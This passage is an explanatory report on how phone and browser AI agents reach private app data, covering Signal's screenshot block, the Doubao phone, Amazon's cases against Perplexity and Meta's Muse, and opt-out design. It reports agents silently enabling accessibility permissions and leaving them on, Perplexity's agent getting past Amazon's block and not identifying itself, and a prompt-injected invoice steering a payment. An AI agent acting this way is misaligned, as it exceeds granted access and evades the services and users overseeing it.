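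In a messaging app, a suggestion list might contain contacts' names, and a toast might quote a message. Developers can find these leaks by recording the screen while they open every menu, dialog and list, because an unprotected pop-up appears over a black background in the recording. Adding the flag is simple when a component gives the app access to its window, as a dialog does. Some of the components on CommonsWare's list don't, so the developer has to replace them or keep private text out of them. In Jetpack Compose, dialogs and pop-ups inherit the flag unless the developer chooses otherwise, so older screens need the most checking.

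**Notifications.** Two days before Signal's announcement, Reuters reported that Meta's Muse had retrieved the text of Signal messages in tests. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) says Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group, helped with the tests. On Android, Muse read the messages in push notifications, using access the user had granted during setup. Nobody had connected Signal to Muse through Meta's tool for linking apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

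Muse read Signal messages that the phone had already decrypted and displayed. Smalley's phrase "broke into" wrongly suggests an attack on the encryption. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. This may be true, but a person who allows notification access so that Muse can remind her of deliveries has probably not considered that it also covers Ana's messages. BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Meta employees had raised concerns that Muse might expose private data.

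Signal's new block would not have prevented this, because notifications don't go through the app's window. Users can prevent it by choosing "No Name or Content" in Signal's notification settings, as Activist Checklist's *Is Apple Intelligence reading my Signal messages?* recommends. The guide is mainly about Apple Intelligence's summaries of incoming messages, but the setting removes the text for any software that reads notifications.

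A developer could hide message content in notifications only for chats that the user marks as sensitive, so that other notifications stay useful. To test whether an agent can read messages through notifications, the developer can send a distinctive phrase to a phone, leave the messaging app closed, and ask the agent what has arrived.

**Assistants that Signal doesn't detect.** If Signal fails to detect an assistant, Screen security stays off and no prompt appears, just as if no assistant had tried to read the screen. A user can check for this by opening a chat, asking the assistant about the screen, and then seeing whether the setting has changed. A developer has to repeat the test for each brand of phone and each assistant, because an app that recognises Gemini on a Pixel might miss another company's assistant on another phone.

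**Files.** Whittaker calls Signal's remedy incomplete because agents can also reach data through the file system. This is clearest when a user takes something out of Signal. If Ben saves a photo from a chat to his phone's gallery, any agent with access to his photos can see it, and the screenshot block doesn't prevent this. A developer can warn users before they save or export something, and can test for the leak with a planted file.

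**Other people's devices.** As on Windows, the phone setting covers only the user's own device, according to Signal's help page. Ben may therefore still expose Ana's messages, for example by turning the block off or reading the chat on a Mac.

This failure is the hardest to notice, since nothing on Ana's phone changes when an assistant reads the chat on Ben's. An app could show whether everyone in a chat has the block on. But this would reveal something about each member's device, and some people might have turned the block off for a private reason, such as a disability. A modified version of the app could also falsely report that the block was on. For a very sensitive conversation, Ana would do better to ask the others what devices they use.

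As on Windows, people who want to take a screenshot of a chat also have to turn off the protection against assistants, and they may forget to turn it back on. Whittaker warns that this can expose the user's and their contacts' messages to AI agents.

The ten-minute pause that Levytam reports on the iPhone works well for people who might forget to turn the block back on. Ben gets his screenshot, and the block returns automatically. But an assistant could capture the chat during those ten minutes. On Windows, Signal advises people to turn off Recall or exclude Signal from it before they disable Screen security, and the same order makes sense on a phone. If Ben has already excluded Signal in Siri's settings, that setting should keep Siri out of the app while he takes his screenshot.

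A developer can also give users less reason to turn off the block. The app could let them save a single message as an image, with the option to remove the sender's name. That image would be as exposed as any other photo, but the rest of the chat would stay protected.

### How the companies responded

Apple, Google and Microsoft have said almost nothing in public about Signal's announcement. Starks (2026) reported in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'* that none of them immediately answered his request for comment on 20 November. Three days later, Smalley reported that Microsoft and Google had declined to comment and Apple had not immediately responded.

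Private talks seem to be going better. Whittaker writes that Signal is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are discussing how their assistants should treat privacy-sensitive apps. She does not mention Microsoft there. On social media she was harsher, accusing operating system makers of integrating agents "recklessly".

Apple has made one relevant change on the Mac, though it concerns other companies' agents and came before Signal's announcement. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters described how Muse could previously reach content on Macs through accessibility access. Apple said that a system update had restricted this route and added permissions specifically for agents. A separate permission makes it possible to refuse an agent without also refusing a screen reader, the distinction Android 16 draws with its declaration. The permission doesn't let Signal block screenshots on the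 Mac, and as of 29 November Signal's Mac app still had no protection of its own.

The companies could also dispute Signal's account of the danger, since Signal has not published its forensic findings. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) found no independent tests of what Apple's or Google's agents store from Signal chats. The Reuters tests concerned Muse, which uses different routes. It is well established that Siri AI and Gemini can read a screen, which is enough to justify a block that users can turn off. Apple and Google could document how much of a chat their assistants keep afterwards, and where, without waiting for Signal to work it out.

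## Refusing agents that operate apps and websites

An assistant that reads a chat on Ben's phone sends nothing to Signal's servers, so Signal cannot detect it there. An agent that orders a taxi or pays a bill contacts the company's servers, which gives the company a chance to refuse it. But the agent uses Ben's account and presses the same buttons he would, so the company first has to work out whether Ben or software is making the request.

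### What changes when software presses the buttons

Suppose Ben asks an agent on his phone to pay a plumber. His bank checks payments for anything unusual for him, such as an unfamiliar phone or a login from another country. The agent's payment would show neither, even if a prompt injection in the plumber's invoice had made the agent pay a thief instead. The bank could look for signs of automation, since criminals also use bots to empty accounts, but those signs become less useful as more honest customers use agents.

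If the money goes to the wrong place, the bank may not be able to tell who was responsible. Its records show that the payment was confirmed on Ben's phone. Ben may have confirmed it himself, told the agent to do it, or asked for something else that the agent misunderstood, and the records could look the same in each case. Refund rules often depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, and lawmakers mostly wrote them with people rather than agents in mind.

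A shop faces less risk of fraud but could lose more advertising revenue. Brands pay to appear at the top of its search results because people look there first, and an agent that compares every result may ignore the order. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalisation in its pages and show customers products without regard to their shopping history. That may make the results worse for customers, but it also makes the page worth less to Amazon's advertisers.

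Some prices and offers also depend on customers' limited patience. A shopper who might check two shops before buying a kettle can have an agent check fifty. Similarly, an app might offer each of its million members 1 yuan a day for opening it, expecting 5% of them to bother. The scheme would then cost 50,000 yuan a day. If half the members have an agent that collects the reward, it costs at least 500,000, and the app's advertisers gain nothing from the extra visits.

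### Signs of automation and possible responses

Services infer automation from several kinds of evidence:

- The software may identify itself. A browser sends each website a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser and its version, and an agent's maker can add the agent's name.
- The connection may come from a data centre, where few people do their shopping.
- On a phone, an app can check whether someone has modified the device and whether an accessibility service is running.
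- The session may look unusual, for example in how evenly spaced the taps are or how many products the account views in an hour.

All but the first of these signs also fit some people. A blind customer has an accessibility service running all day. Someone with limited use of her hands may enter text with a switch or by voice, and an employee on a company network may appear to connect from a data centre.

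Where people far outnumber agents, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more people than agents. Suppose agents account for 2% of 100,000 sessions on a hypothetical service, and the detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 3% of the people. It flags 1,800 agents and 2,940 people, so 62% of the flagged sessions belong to people. A service should estimate its own rates by checking a sample of flagged sessions before it refuses anyone.

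| Response | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It tells the user what the service has noticed, and does little harm if the detector is wrong | The agent may dismiss it before the user sees it |
| Extra verification | It brings the user back for the step that matters, such as a payment | It interrupts people too, and some checks are hard for disabled users |
| Logout | It ends a session that a criminal may control | It can cut the owner off from messages or money |
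| Refusal | It stops losses and server load at once | It turns away people whom the detector wrongly flags, and stops harmless uses |
| Separate interface | The service knows when it is dealing with an agent and can set limits | Someone has to build it, and the service may leave out what users most want |

For a bank, extra verification is usually the best choice. Showing Ben the recipient and the amount and asking for his fingerprint gives some protection against a misled agent, whether or not the bank's detector noticed one. Logging the user out makes more sense when other signs suggest that someone has stolen the account. A service that refuses a session should say that it suspects automation and offer a way to reach a person, because the customer may be one of the 2,940.

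### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, tested these responses on a large scale when it launched the Nubia M153, a phone with a built-in agent, on 1 December 2025. ZTE co-developed the phone. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) says the phone cost 3,499 yuan, about $500, and sold out immediately. In ByteDance's demonstration video, the agent compared prices across rival shopping apps and booked restaurants.

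Sacks (*China's Agentic AI Controversy*, 2026) traces the agent's power to an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps and keystrokes to any app. Android reserves this permission for software signed with the phone maker's key, so users cannot grant it to an ordinary app, and ByteDance needed a partner like ZTE. The agent also had system access to the screen. For each step of a task, the phone uploaded a screenshot to ByteDance's cloud, where a model planned what to do. Sacks cites an industry expert who said that ByteDance did not store these screenshots or train models on them.

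The apps had no part in this arrangement. They could not rely on blocking screen capture, because the phone's maker was working with the agent's maker. The agent's taps also looked like a person's, so the apps could identify it by little more than the phone's model and the pattern of use.

Many large apps blocked the phone within days. Some of its users could not log in to WeChat, the messaging and payment app that Sacks calls essential to communicating with anyone in China. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the phone. Banks objected that they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

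WeChat said that the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls, and its owner, Tencent, denied targeting it. Both statements could be true, since a system that detects automated input might block the agent without anyone at Tencent having singled it out. But Tencent knew the cause soon afterwards and could have adjusted the system, so the denial better explains how the refusals started than why they continued.

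ByteDance quickly gave in and disabled the agent's ability to operate WeChat. It then restricted the agent in financial apps, reward schemes and games, citing security and fairness. According to Caixin Global, most phone makers that ByteDance approached declined to give its agent such deep access. By March 2026 ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and others, and Sacks thought it might sell AI phones abroad next.

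### Security or business?

The security explanation is convincing for payments. A bank can't rely on its fraud checks if it can't tell a customer from a program, and ByteDance's withdrawal from financial apps suggests that it did not want to defend that use. Users also had reason to worry. In a viral video, one user found that the bank balance on his Doubao phone was visible on other devices signed in to Doubao. He had not expected to see it there, though the video does not establish what ByteDance stored.

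Security explains Taobao's refusal less well. Product prices are not secret, and Taobao could have let the agent browse but blocked it from the checkout. Taobao also had an obvious commercial motive, because ByteDance runs a competing shopping business inside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

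WeChat's refusal is harder to judge. The app handles payments, and its chats contain other people's messages, so someone in Ana's position has reason to want agents kept out. But Tencent has often cited privacy when acting against competitors. In 2017, it reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on the owner's WeChat conversations, and in 2020 it blocked links to Alibaba's and ByteDance's workplace apps. A few weeks before the Doubao phone came out, WeChat users reported that Tencent seemed to have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls.

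A company would behave in much the same way whether it had one of these motives or both, so the refusals alone can't show which apply. A better test would be whether these apps admit an agent that meets published security conditions. Alipay has partly done this with Zhixiabao, a portal through which agents can use functions such as food delivery. The portal is safer than letting an agent operate a payment app freely, and it keeps Alipay in control of what agents can do.

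### Whose permission an agent needs in China

The Doubao dispute raised the question of whether an agent needs permission from the app as well as from the user. Sacks describes two positions. One would require agents to get authorisation from each app under criteria the companies negotiate. The other holds that no further permission is needed, because the data belongs to the owner of the device, who has already told the agent to act.

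Chinese courts had faced a similar question about data sharing. In a 2016 dispute between the social network Weibo and the networking app Maimai, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court said that an outside app needed three authorisations to collect user data through a platform's official interface. The user had to let the platform collect the data, the platform had to let the outside app have it, and the user had to agree to that second use. This rule favours the apps, but Maimai collected data about many people through an interface Weibo had built for developers, whereas the Doubao agent works on its owner's phone through the ordinary screens.

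In March 2026, Sacks found no rule that stopped phone makers from granting INJECT_EVENTS to an AI agent, and ByteDance said that it used the permission only with the user's explicit consent. Regulators seemed to be watching how the phone was used before deciding what to do. A financial technology industry alliance had published preliminary guidelines on handling data in financial agents. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposed a standard, possibly mandatory, that would require the agent to detect risky steps, such as transfers, and hand control back to the user.

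Chen's proposal would solve much of the banks' problem without giving every app a veto, but it would do little for people whose messages the agent reads. Sacks reports another proposal that would help them by requiring phones to process chat logs and photo albums on the device. Industry experts expected new Chinese standards to follow, so a developer who plans to release an agent in China should check the current rules on both permissions.

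### Amazon v. Perplexity

US courts have considered the same question in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. It can also buy the item through the user's Amazon account. Perplexity says the login details stay on the user's computer.

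Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed to operate in the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. Amazon also says it contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. It sued in November.

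Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation to enter password-protected accounts, whatever the customers had agreed to. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported this argument. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given permission.

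Perplexity replied that it had not accessed Amazon's servers and that the only relevant access was "by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that, on appeal, Perplexity also accused Amazon of suppressing competition so that it could promote its own AI tools and show people more advertising. Amazon's AI tools include Rufus, an assistant that recommends items and manages carts, and Buy For Me, which lets people shop across brands in Amazon's app (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

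On 9 March 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Amazon likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of whether its customers had. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, before it took effect.

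On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. McCarthy (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The CFAA punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it is the user who accesses Amazon, through their own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court also said an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

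The decision is narrow. The court said that Perplexity was probably not the party doing the accessing, so it did not decide whose permission Perplexity would have needed, or whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. The judges limited the holding to the CFAA's idea of access and to the facts before them, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

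EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right because users operate the tool. Law professor Eric Goldman is less certain that this reasoning will last. In comments on McCarthy's post, he writes that the opinion gives courts reason to examine exactly what an agent's maker does to help its users, and that a maker who does too much could become the legally relevant actor. He also raises the possibility that Amazon might have claims against users if they are the ones accessing its site against its wishes.

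Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and should be able to set the terms on which agents enter (petition summarised in MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. This could matter a great deal if the inconsistency concerns how much of the work those servers do, because the ruling treats the Assistant as the user's tool.

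At the start of December 2026, Amazon has no injunction against Comet, and the August opinion makes a CFAA claim hard to win against an agent that works on the user's own computer. Amazon can still enforce its Conditions of Use as a contract against the customers who accepted them, for instance by closing their accounts. To hold Perplexity liable, it may have to show that Perplexity also accepted the terms or wrongfully led customers to break them. A shop that wins by enforcing its terms gets the control it wanted but leaves its customers worse off.

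### Muse, in the cloud and on the device

Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after the agent launched. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching the Conditions of Use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta declined. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

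Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each user's agent runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, which also stores the credentials for any service the person connects. The companies may therefore agree that Meta holds the passwords. Meta also says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. This could keep a misled agent from revealing a password, but it does not address a shop's objection to another company having it.

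The cloud computer may also matter in court. The Ninth Circuit stressed that Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers. Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers, an arrangement that looks more like the one in *Power Ventures*. Meta could reply that the user still gives the orders and can watch the browser, but it would have a harder case than Perplexity.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared agents like Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weak for an agent that only does what one customer could do at the same checkout, but stronger if the agent's maker takes a share of the sale. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse has no advertising but that Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

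Muse can also reach content on people's own devices through notification access on Android. On Macs, it could do so through accessibility access until Apple restricted it. *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* (Shabanov, 2026) reports that Meta is preparing to let Muse view the screen continuously, with no date for a wide release.

Agents that rely on accessibility permissions are a problem in China too. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank affiliated with a Chinese media company, tested six phones with AI agents. Sacks writes that the agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users, which let them see bank card passwords and chat logs and operate the screen. Some phones turned the permission off after the task. Others turned it on to hail a ride with Didi and left it on, so the user's banking app could still be exposed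 days later.

A bank can respond by checking whether an accessibility service is running, but refusing everyone who has one running would shut out its blind customers. Android 16's flag for sensitive views avoids this problem. The bank should set it on the button that sends money but not on the page that lists branch opening hours.

### Declared functions and agents that identify themselves

Many of these disputes arise because agents use screens that companies designed for people. An app can instead declare functions for agents to call, listing the information that each one needs. Apple's system for this is App Intents, and Android's is AppFunctions. On the web and in other software, many developers use the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A shop's declaration might contain the following:

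```text
Function:   reorder
Needs:      a past order, an address already on the account
Returns:    items, total price, delivery date
Conditions: device unlocked, user has confirmed the total
```

When Ben asks for more coffee, the agent picks this function and fills in the order and the address. The platform checks the conditions, and the shop carries out the order and returns the result. The agent doesn't have to find a button, so it can't tap the wrong one, and it sees only what the function returns. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* says that developers can require a confirmation or an unlocked device, and that the system also triggers these checks based on its own risk assessment.

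The shop also knows that a call to a declared function comes from software, though not necessarily whose. A user-agent string can name the agent, but any program can send any name. A digital signature is more reliable. The agent's maker publishes one key and signs each request with a matching secret key, so the shop can verify which company's software sent it. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, defines how to do this. The signature does not prove that Ben asked for the purchase. For that, the shop can have him log in once and approve a token, a credential that lets this agent perform certain actions until he revokes it. The agent then doesn't need his password.

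An agent that identifies itself is easier to refuse, so Perplexity had little reason to name its Assistant to a shop that had already said it would not admit the agent. Agents are more likely to identify themselves if services publish what identified agents may do and keep to those rules. The campaign group Fight for the Future instead proposes, in its *AI Snitches* campaign, that all agents be required to declare themselves in chats and that developers be able to block agents in a way that users can't override. Such a block would protect Ana from Ben's agent in a messaging app, but it would also let a shop prevent agents from comparing its prices with those of other shops.

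By declaring the functions an agent can call, a service regains much of the control it loses when an agent taps through its app. Amazon could offer a function for reordering coffee but none for finding the cheapest brand, or it could return sponsored products first. Hendrickson's principle that services decide whether to take part would also affect comparisons across shops. If five shops sell a kettle and the two cheapest stay out, an agent limited to participating shops would report the third-cheapest price as the lowest. The user might not know that any shops were missing unless the agent listed those it could not check.

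The platform's owner gains as well, because it chooses which agents may call the functions and often which app gets the job. If Ben says "get me a taxi" and has three taxi apps, the assistant may pick one. In *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026), Google tells Android developers that success is shifting from getting people to open an app to completing their tasks. An app that completes tasks in the background has fewer chances to show its name or advertising, and depends more on the assistant to choose it. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) raises the question of how money will change hands when an agent does the buying. Apps might pay assistants for orders, much as brands now pay shops for a place in the search results. European interoperability law may limit how far a platform can reserve these functions for its own assistant.

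Smaller developers may have the least influence. Sacks says Samsung's Galaxy S26 relies mainly on access that the 200 most popular apps have granted, while Samsung develops a fallback that reads the screen and taps like a person. Such a fallback could let an agent operate an app that offers it no functions. The agent couldn't tell from the missing functions whether the developer had decided against agents or hadn't built anything for them.

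## Designing an opt-out that every assistant must follow

An explicit opt-out would show agents whether a developer has refused them. It could also let Signal keep assistants out of its chats without blocking its users' own screenshots. Developers can't build it alone, because assistants read apps through the operating system. Apple, Google and Microsoft would have to provide it and apply it to their own assistants.

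### What Signal and EFF ask for

In November 2026, Signal's Whittaker demanded that these companies give developers an easy, documented way to opt an app out of AI access without making the app less useful. The opt-out should cover screen reading, files, notifications, programming interfaces and other routes through the operating system. She also asked for technical specifications of how the AI agents access and process data.

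EFF wants a setting that users control. In January 2026, its Encrypt It Already campaign called on Apple and Google to offer AI permissions for each app, according to MacRumors' *Apple Called Out in New 'Encrypt It Already' Campaign* (2026). Klosowski repeats the request, saying that people should be able to keep the system's AI out of an app even if they lose some features, and that the setting should be easy to understand.

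The two requests differ on lost features. Ben can decide for himself that privacy is worth losing Siri's help in one app. A developer who opts out makes that decision for every user, so Signal has more reason to insist that the rest of the app keep working.

### Who should set the restriction

A user setting is the easiest to justify, because Ben owns the phone and bears the inconvenience. It also works for apps whose developers have never thought about AI. But Ben has to know that the setting exists, and it does little to protect Ana if the other people in the chat don't turn it on.

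With a developer opt-out, one decision protects everyone who uses the app. The developer also knows which parts of the app are private and can leave the rest open. But a developer can also use the opt-out to protect its business.

Only a restriction set by the sender would give Ana a say. She could mark a chat as closed to AI, and Ben's phone would apply the mark when it displayed her messages. People could misuse the mark too. A fraudster could use it to keep out an assistant that might have warned Ben about the scam, and someone sending threats could use it to stop the victim from getting an assistant's help with them. Ben therefore needs a way to override the mark, and Ana should know that he can.

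The platform doesn't need a separate mechanism for each of these people. Ana's app can send her mark along with the message, and Ben's app can pass it to the platform in the same way as the developer's own restriction. The platform then applies one rule to each view, meaning each part of the screen:

```text
may read = U and (not R or O)

U: the user allows this assistant in this app
R: the developer or someone in the chat has restricted this view
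O: the user has overridden that restriction
```

If Ben allows Siri in his messaging app but Ana restricts their chat, Siri gets no data from that chat until Ben overrides her restriction. If Ben has excluded the whole app, neither Ana nor the developer can give Siri access. For a bank's security codes, the platform could offer no override.

### What the opt-out covers and where it takes effect

An opt-out that covers only screenshots would miss much of what Siri AI uses. Scientific American describes a "system orchestrator" that combines a search index, information on the screen and tools that act inside apps.

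The platform can close these channels more precisely than an app can. It handles both the user's screenshots and the assistant's screen captures, so it could allow the user's and block the assistant's. It could show a notification on the lock screen but withhold the text from agents. Android 15 already does something similar by hiding one-time passwords from most apps that read notifications. Saved files are harder to protect. If Ben takes a screenshot of Ana's chat, the platform would have to attach the restriction to the image or ask him whether his assistant may use it.

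A platform can enforce an opt-out by withholding the content from the assistant. This works even if a prompt injection has misled the assistant, and a developer can test it by planting a phrase in the content and checking whether it reaches the assistant. The platform can also hand over the content and use a label to ask the assistant not to use it in certain ways. Labels allow finer distinctions, such as letting an assistant check a chat for fraud but not summarise it, but they work only if every assistant follows them. Withholding is therefore safer for private messages, while labels make more sense where some uses are welcome, as when a shop lets agents compare prices but doesn't want them to place orders.

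A messaging app could declare its restriction like this, if platforms supported it:

```text
View:            chat messages
AI reading:      off, on every channel
Sending replies: allowed after the user confirms the text
Applies to:      all assistants and agents, including the platform's own
Screen readers:  allowed
User override:   available
```

Ben could still use Siri to dictate a reply while driving, but Siri couldn't read him the message he was answering unless he used the override. Applying the line on screen readers would require a reliable way to tell them from agents, such as the accessibility declaration in Android 16.

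The opt-out must also apply to third-party agents. If it covered only the platform's own assistant, a user who installed Muse would reopen the channels the developer had closed. Whittaker asks for tools against such agents separately from her two main demands, but one restriction could cover both if the platform enforced it whenever any program requested the content.

Signal's demand for specifications matters because developers can't rely on an opt-out if they don't know what it stops. A useful specification would state, for each channel, when an assistant collects content, where it sends that content, how long anyone keeps it and which setting prevents this. Users also need to see what assistants have done on their devices. Google has promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard will show which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. This could reveal that an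 assistant had used a restricted app, but not what it read there.

The remaining choice is whether assistants can access an app by default. EFF argues that AI built into a device should not access encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. This is a reasonable default for messaging, but it would be excessive for every app, because users who had to approve an assistant separately for their recipe, timetable and weather apps would soon stop reading the prompts. Platforms could allow access to ordinary apps by default and require users to opt in for any app or view that its developer declares to contain private conversations.

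### The controls available in December 2026

Apple has gone furthest in meeting EFF's request. When Siri AI launched in September, users had to change several settings to limit its access to an app, and neither they nor developers could block Onscreen Awareness. In iOS 27.2, released in October, Apple added a list called Excluded Apps to Siri's settings. Once a user adds Signal to the list, Siri AI can't access Signal's content or answer questions about what the app shows on screen. *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri*, by Evans (2026), still recommended the setting on 1 December.

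*The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) points out that Apple's release notes don't explain what Siri can still do with an excluded app. The article infers that the app's content stays on the device because Siri can't access it, which is plausible, but a developer should test it. The setting applies only to whole apps, so a user who excludes Messages can no longer have Siri read messages aloud or reply to them. EFF takes this as a sign that the setting works. It would like Apple to add an option to use only on-device AI, as Samsung does for Galaxy AI.

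Google divides the same job among several settings. In a list called Connected Apps, users choose which apps Gemini can connect to. Its Device Assistance entry lets Gemini read notifications. Gemini also needs that entry for basic tasks such as setting a timer, so EFF expects that most people have it on. Another setting, "Use screen and app data", controls whether Gemini may look at the screen. Users can turn each of these off only for all apps at once, and EFF wants Google to let them choose for each app.

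Users can't easily protect themselves by being careful about what they ask. When Gemini began to determine automatically whether a question needed the screen, Android Authority's *Gemini stops making you manually hit 'Ask about screen'* (2025) found that it recognised such questions only about half the time. Google may have improved this since, but users still can't be sure in advance whether a question will lead to a screenshot.

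WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy, introduced in April 2025, comes closest to a restriction that Ana could set. When someone in a chat turns it on, it applies to everyone there. It stops them from exporting the chat, saving its media automatically and using its messages for WhatsApp's AI features. Group administrators can reserve the setting for themselves. However, the setting controls only WhatsApp, so it doesn't stop the phone's own assistant, which reads the screen through the operating system.

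| Control | Who sets it | What it covers | Where it takes effect | Other companies' agents | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded Apps, iOS 27.2 | User, for each app | Siri, search and suggestions, including Onscreen Awareness | In the platform, though Apple has not documented the exact point | Not bound | No apps excluded |
| Gemini's Connected Apps | User, for each app, where the developer supports the connection | Data and functions of connected apps, and notifications through Device Assistance | At the connection | Not bound | Opt-in, though many people need Device Assistance |
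| Gemini's screen context | User, for all apps together | Screen text and screenshots | Before Gemini reads the screen | Not bound | Stays on until the user turns it off |
| Gemini's app automation | User, with a settings switch for each app promised for later in 2026 | Operating apps and reading their screens to do so | Before Gemini opens the app | Not bound | Gemini works only in apps the user allows |
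| Recall's app and website filters | User, or a browser for its private windows | Saved snapshots | Before Recall saves a snapshot | Not bound | Private browsing in supported browsers excluded, other apps mostly included |
| WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy | A participant, or an administrator in some groups | Exports, automatic media saving and WhatsApp's AI features | In everyone's WhatsApp app | Not bound if they read the screen | Off |

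None of these controls binds every assistant, and none gives an ordinary app's developer the opt-out that Signal wants. Recall also has a filter for sensitive information, but the filter has to examine content first and misses much of what is sensitive. Excluding a whole app doesn't require software to recognise which content is private.

### What happened to opt-out signals on the web

Websites have used restriction signals for three decades, mostly without a way to enforce them. The oldest is robots.txt, which Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. A site publishes a text file that lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit which parts of the site. A crawler that follows the convention reads the file first and skips the pages closed to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022 and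 warned in it that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a site that needs to keep something private must use a password or another barrier.

Search engines had good reasons to follow robots.txt because they depended on websites' goodwill and sent them visitors in return. An AI company that uses a page to answer a question may not send the site any visitors. The site then has more reason to refuse access, and the company has less reason to respect that refusal.

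In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and used the logs to track how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from concern about these bots because it sells publishers tools for charging them, but its figures are consistent with the university's logs.

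Some companies argue that robots.txt does not apply when a user has asked for a page. Google, for example, says the fetchers it uses for such requests generally ignore the file. A platform assistant could make the same argument about almost everything it reads, since it usually acts on a user's question. An opt-out for apps should therefore state that it applies even when the assistant is acting on a user's request.

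Do Not Track was a signal that browsers could add to each request, from about 2010, asking the site not to track the user. Companies and privacy advocates never agreed on what "tracking" meant or what a site had to do in response. In 2012, Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers said it no longer expressed a user's choice. A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal but did not require them to obey it. The working group on the standard closed in 2019. A Berlin court ruled in 2023 that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored the signal, but by then most websites had ignored it for years. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

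Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. A browser sends one line that asks the site not to sell or share the user's data. The difference is that California had already given people a legal right to refuse such sales, and its regulations require businesses to treat the signal as exercising that right. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring these signals, among other violations. From 1 January 2027, another California law will require browsers to let users send an opt-out signal.

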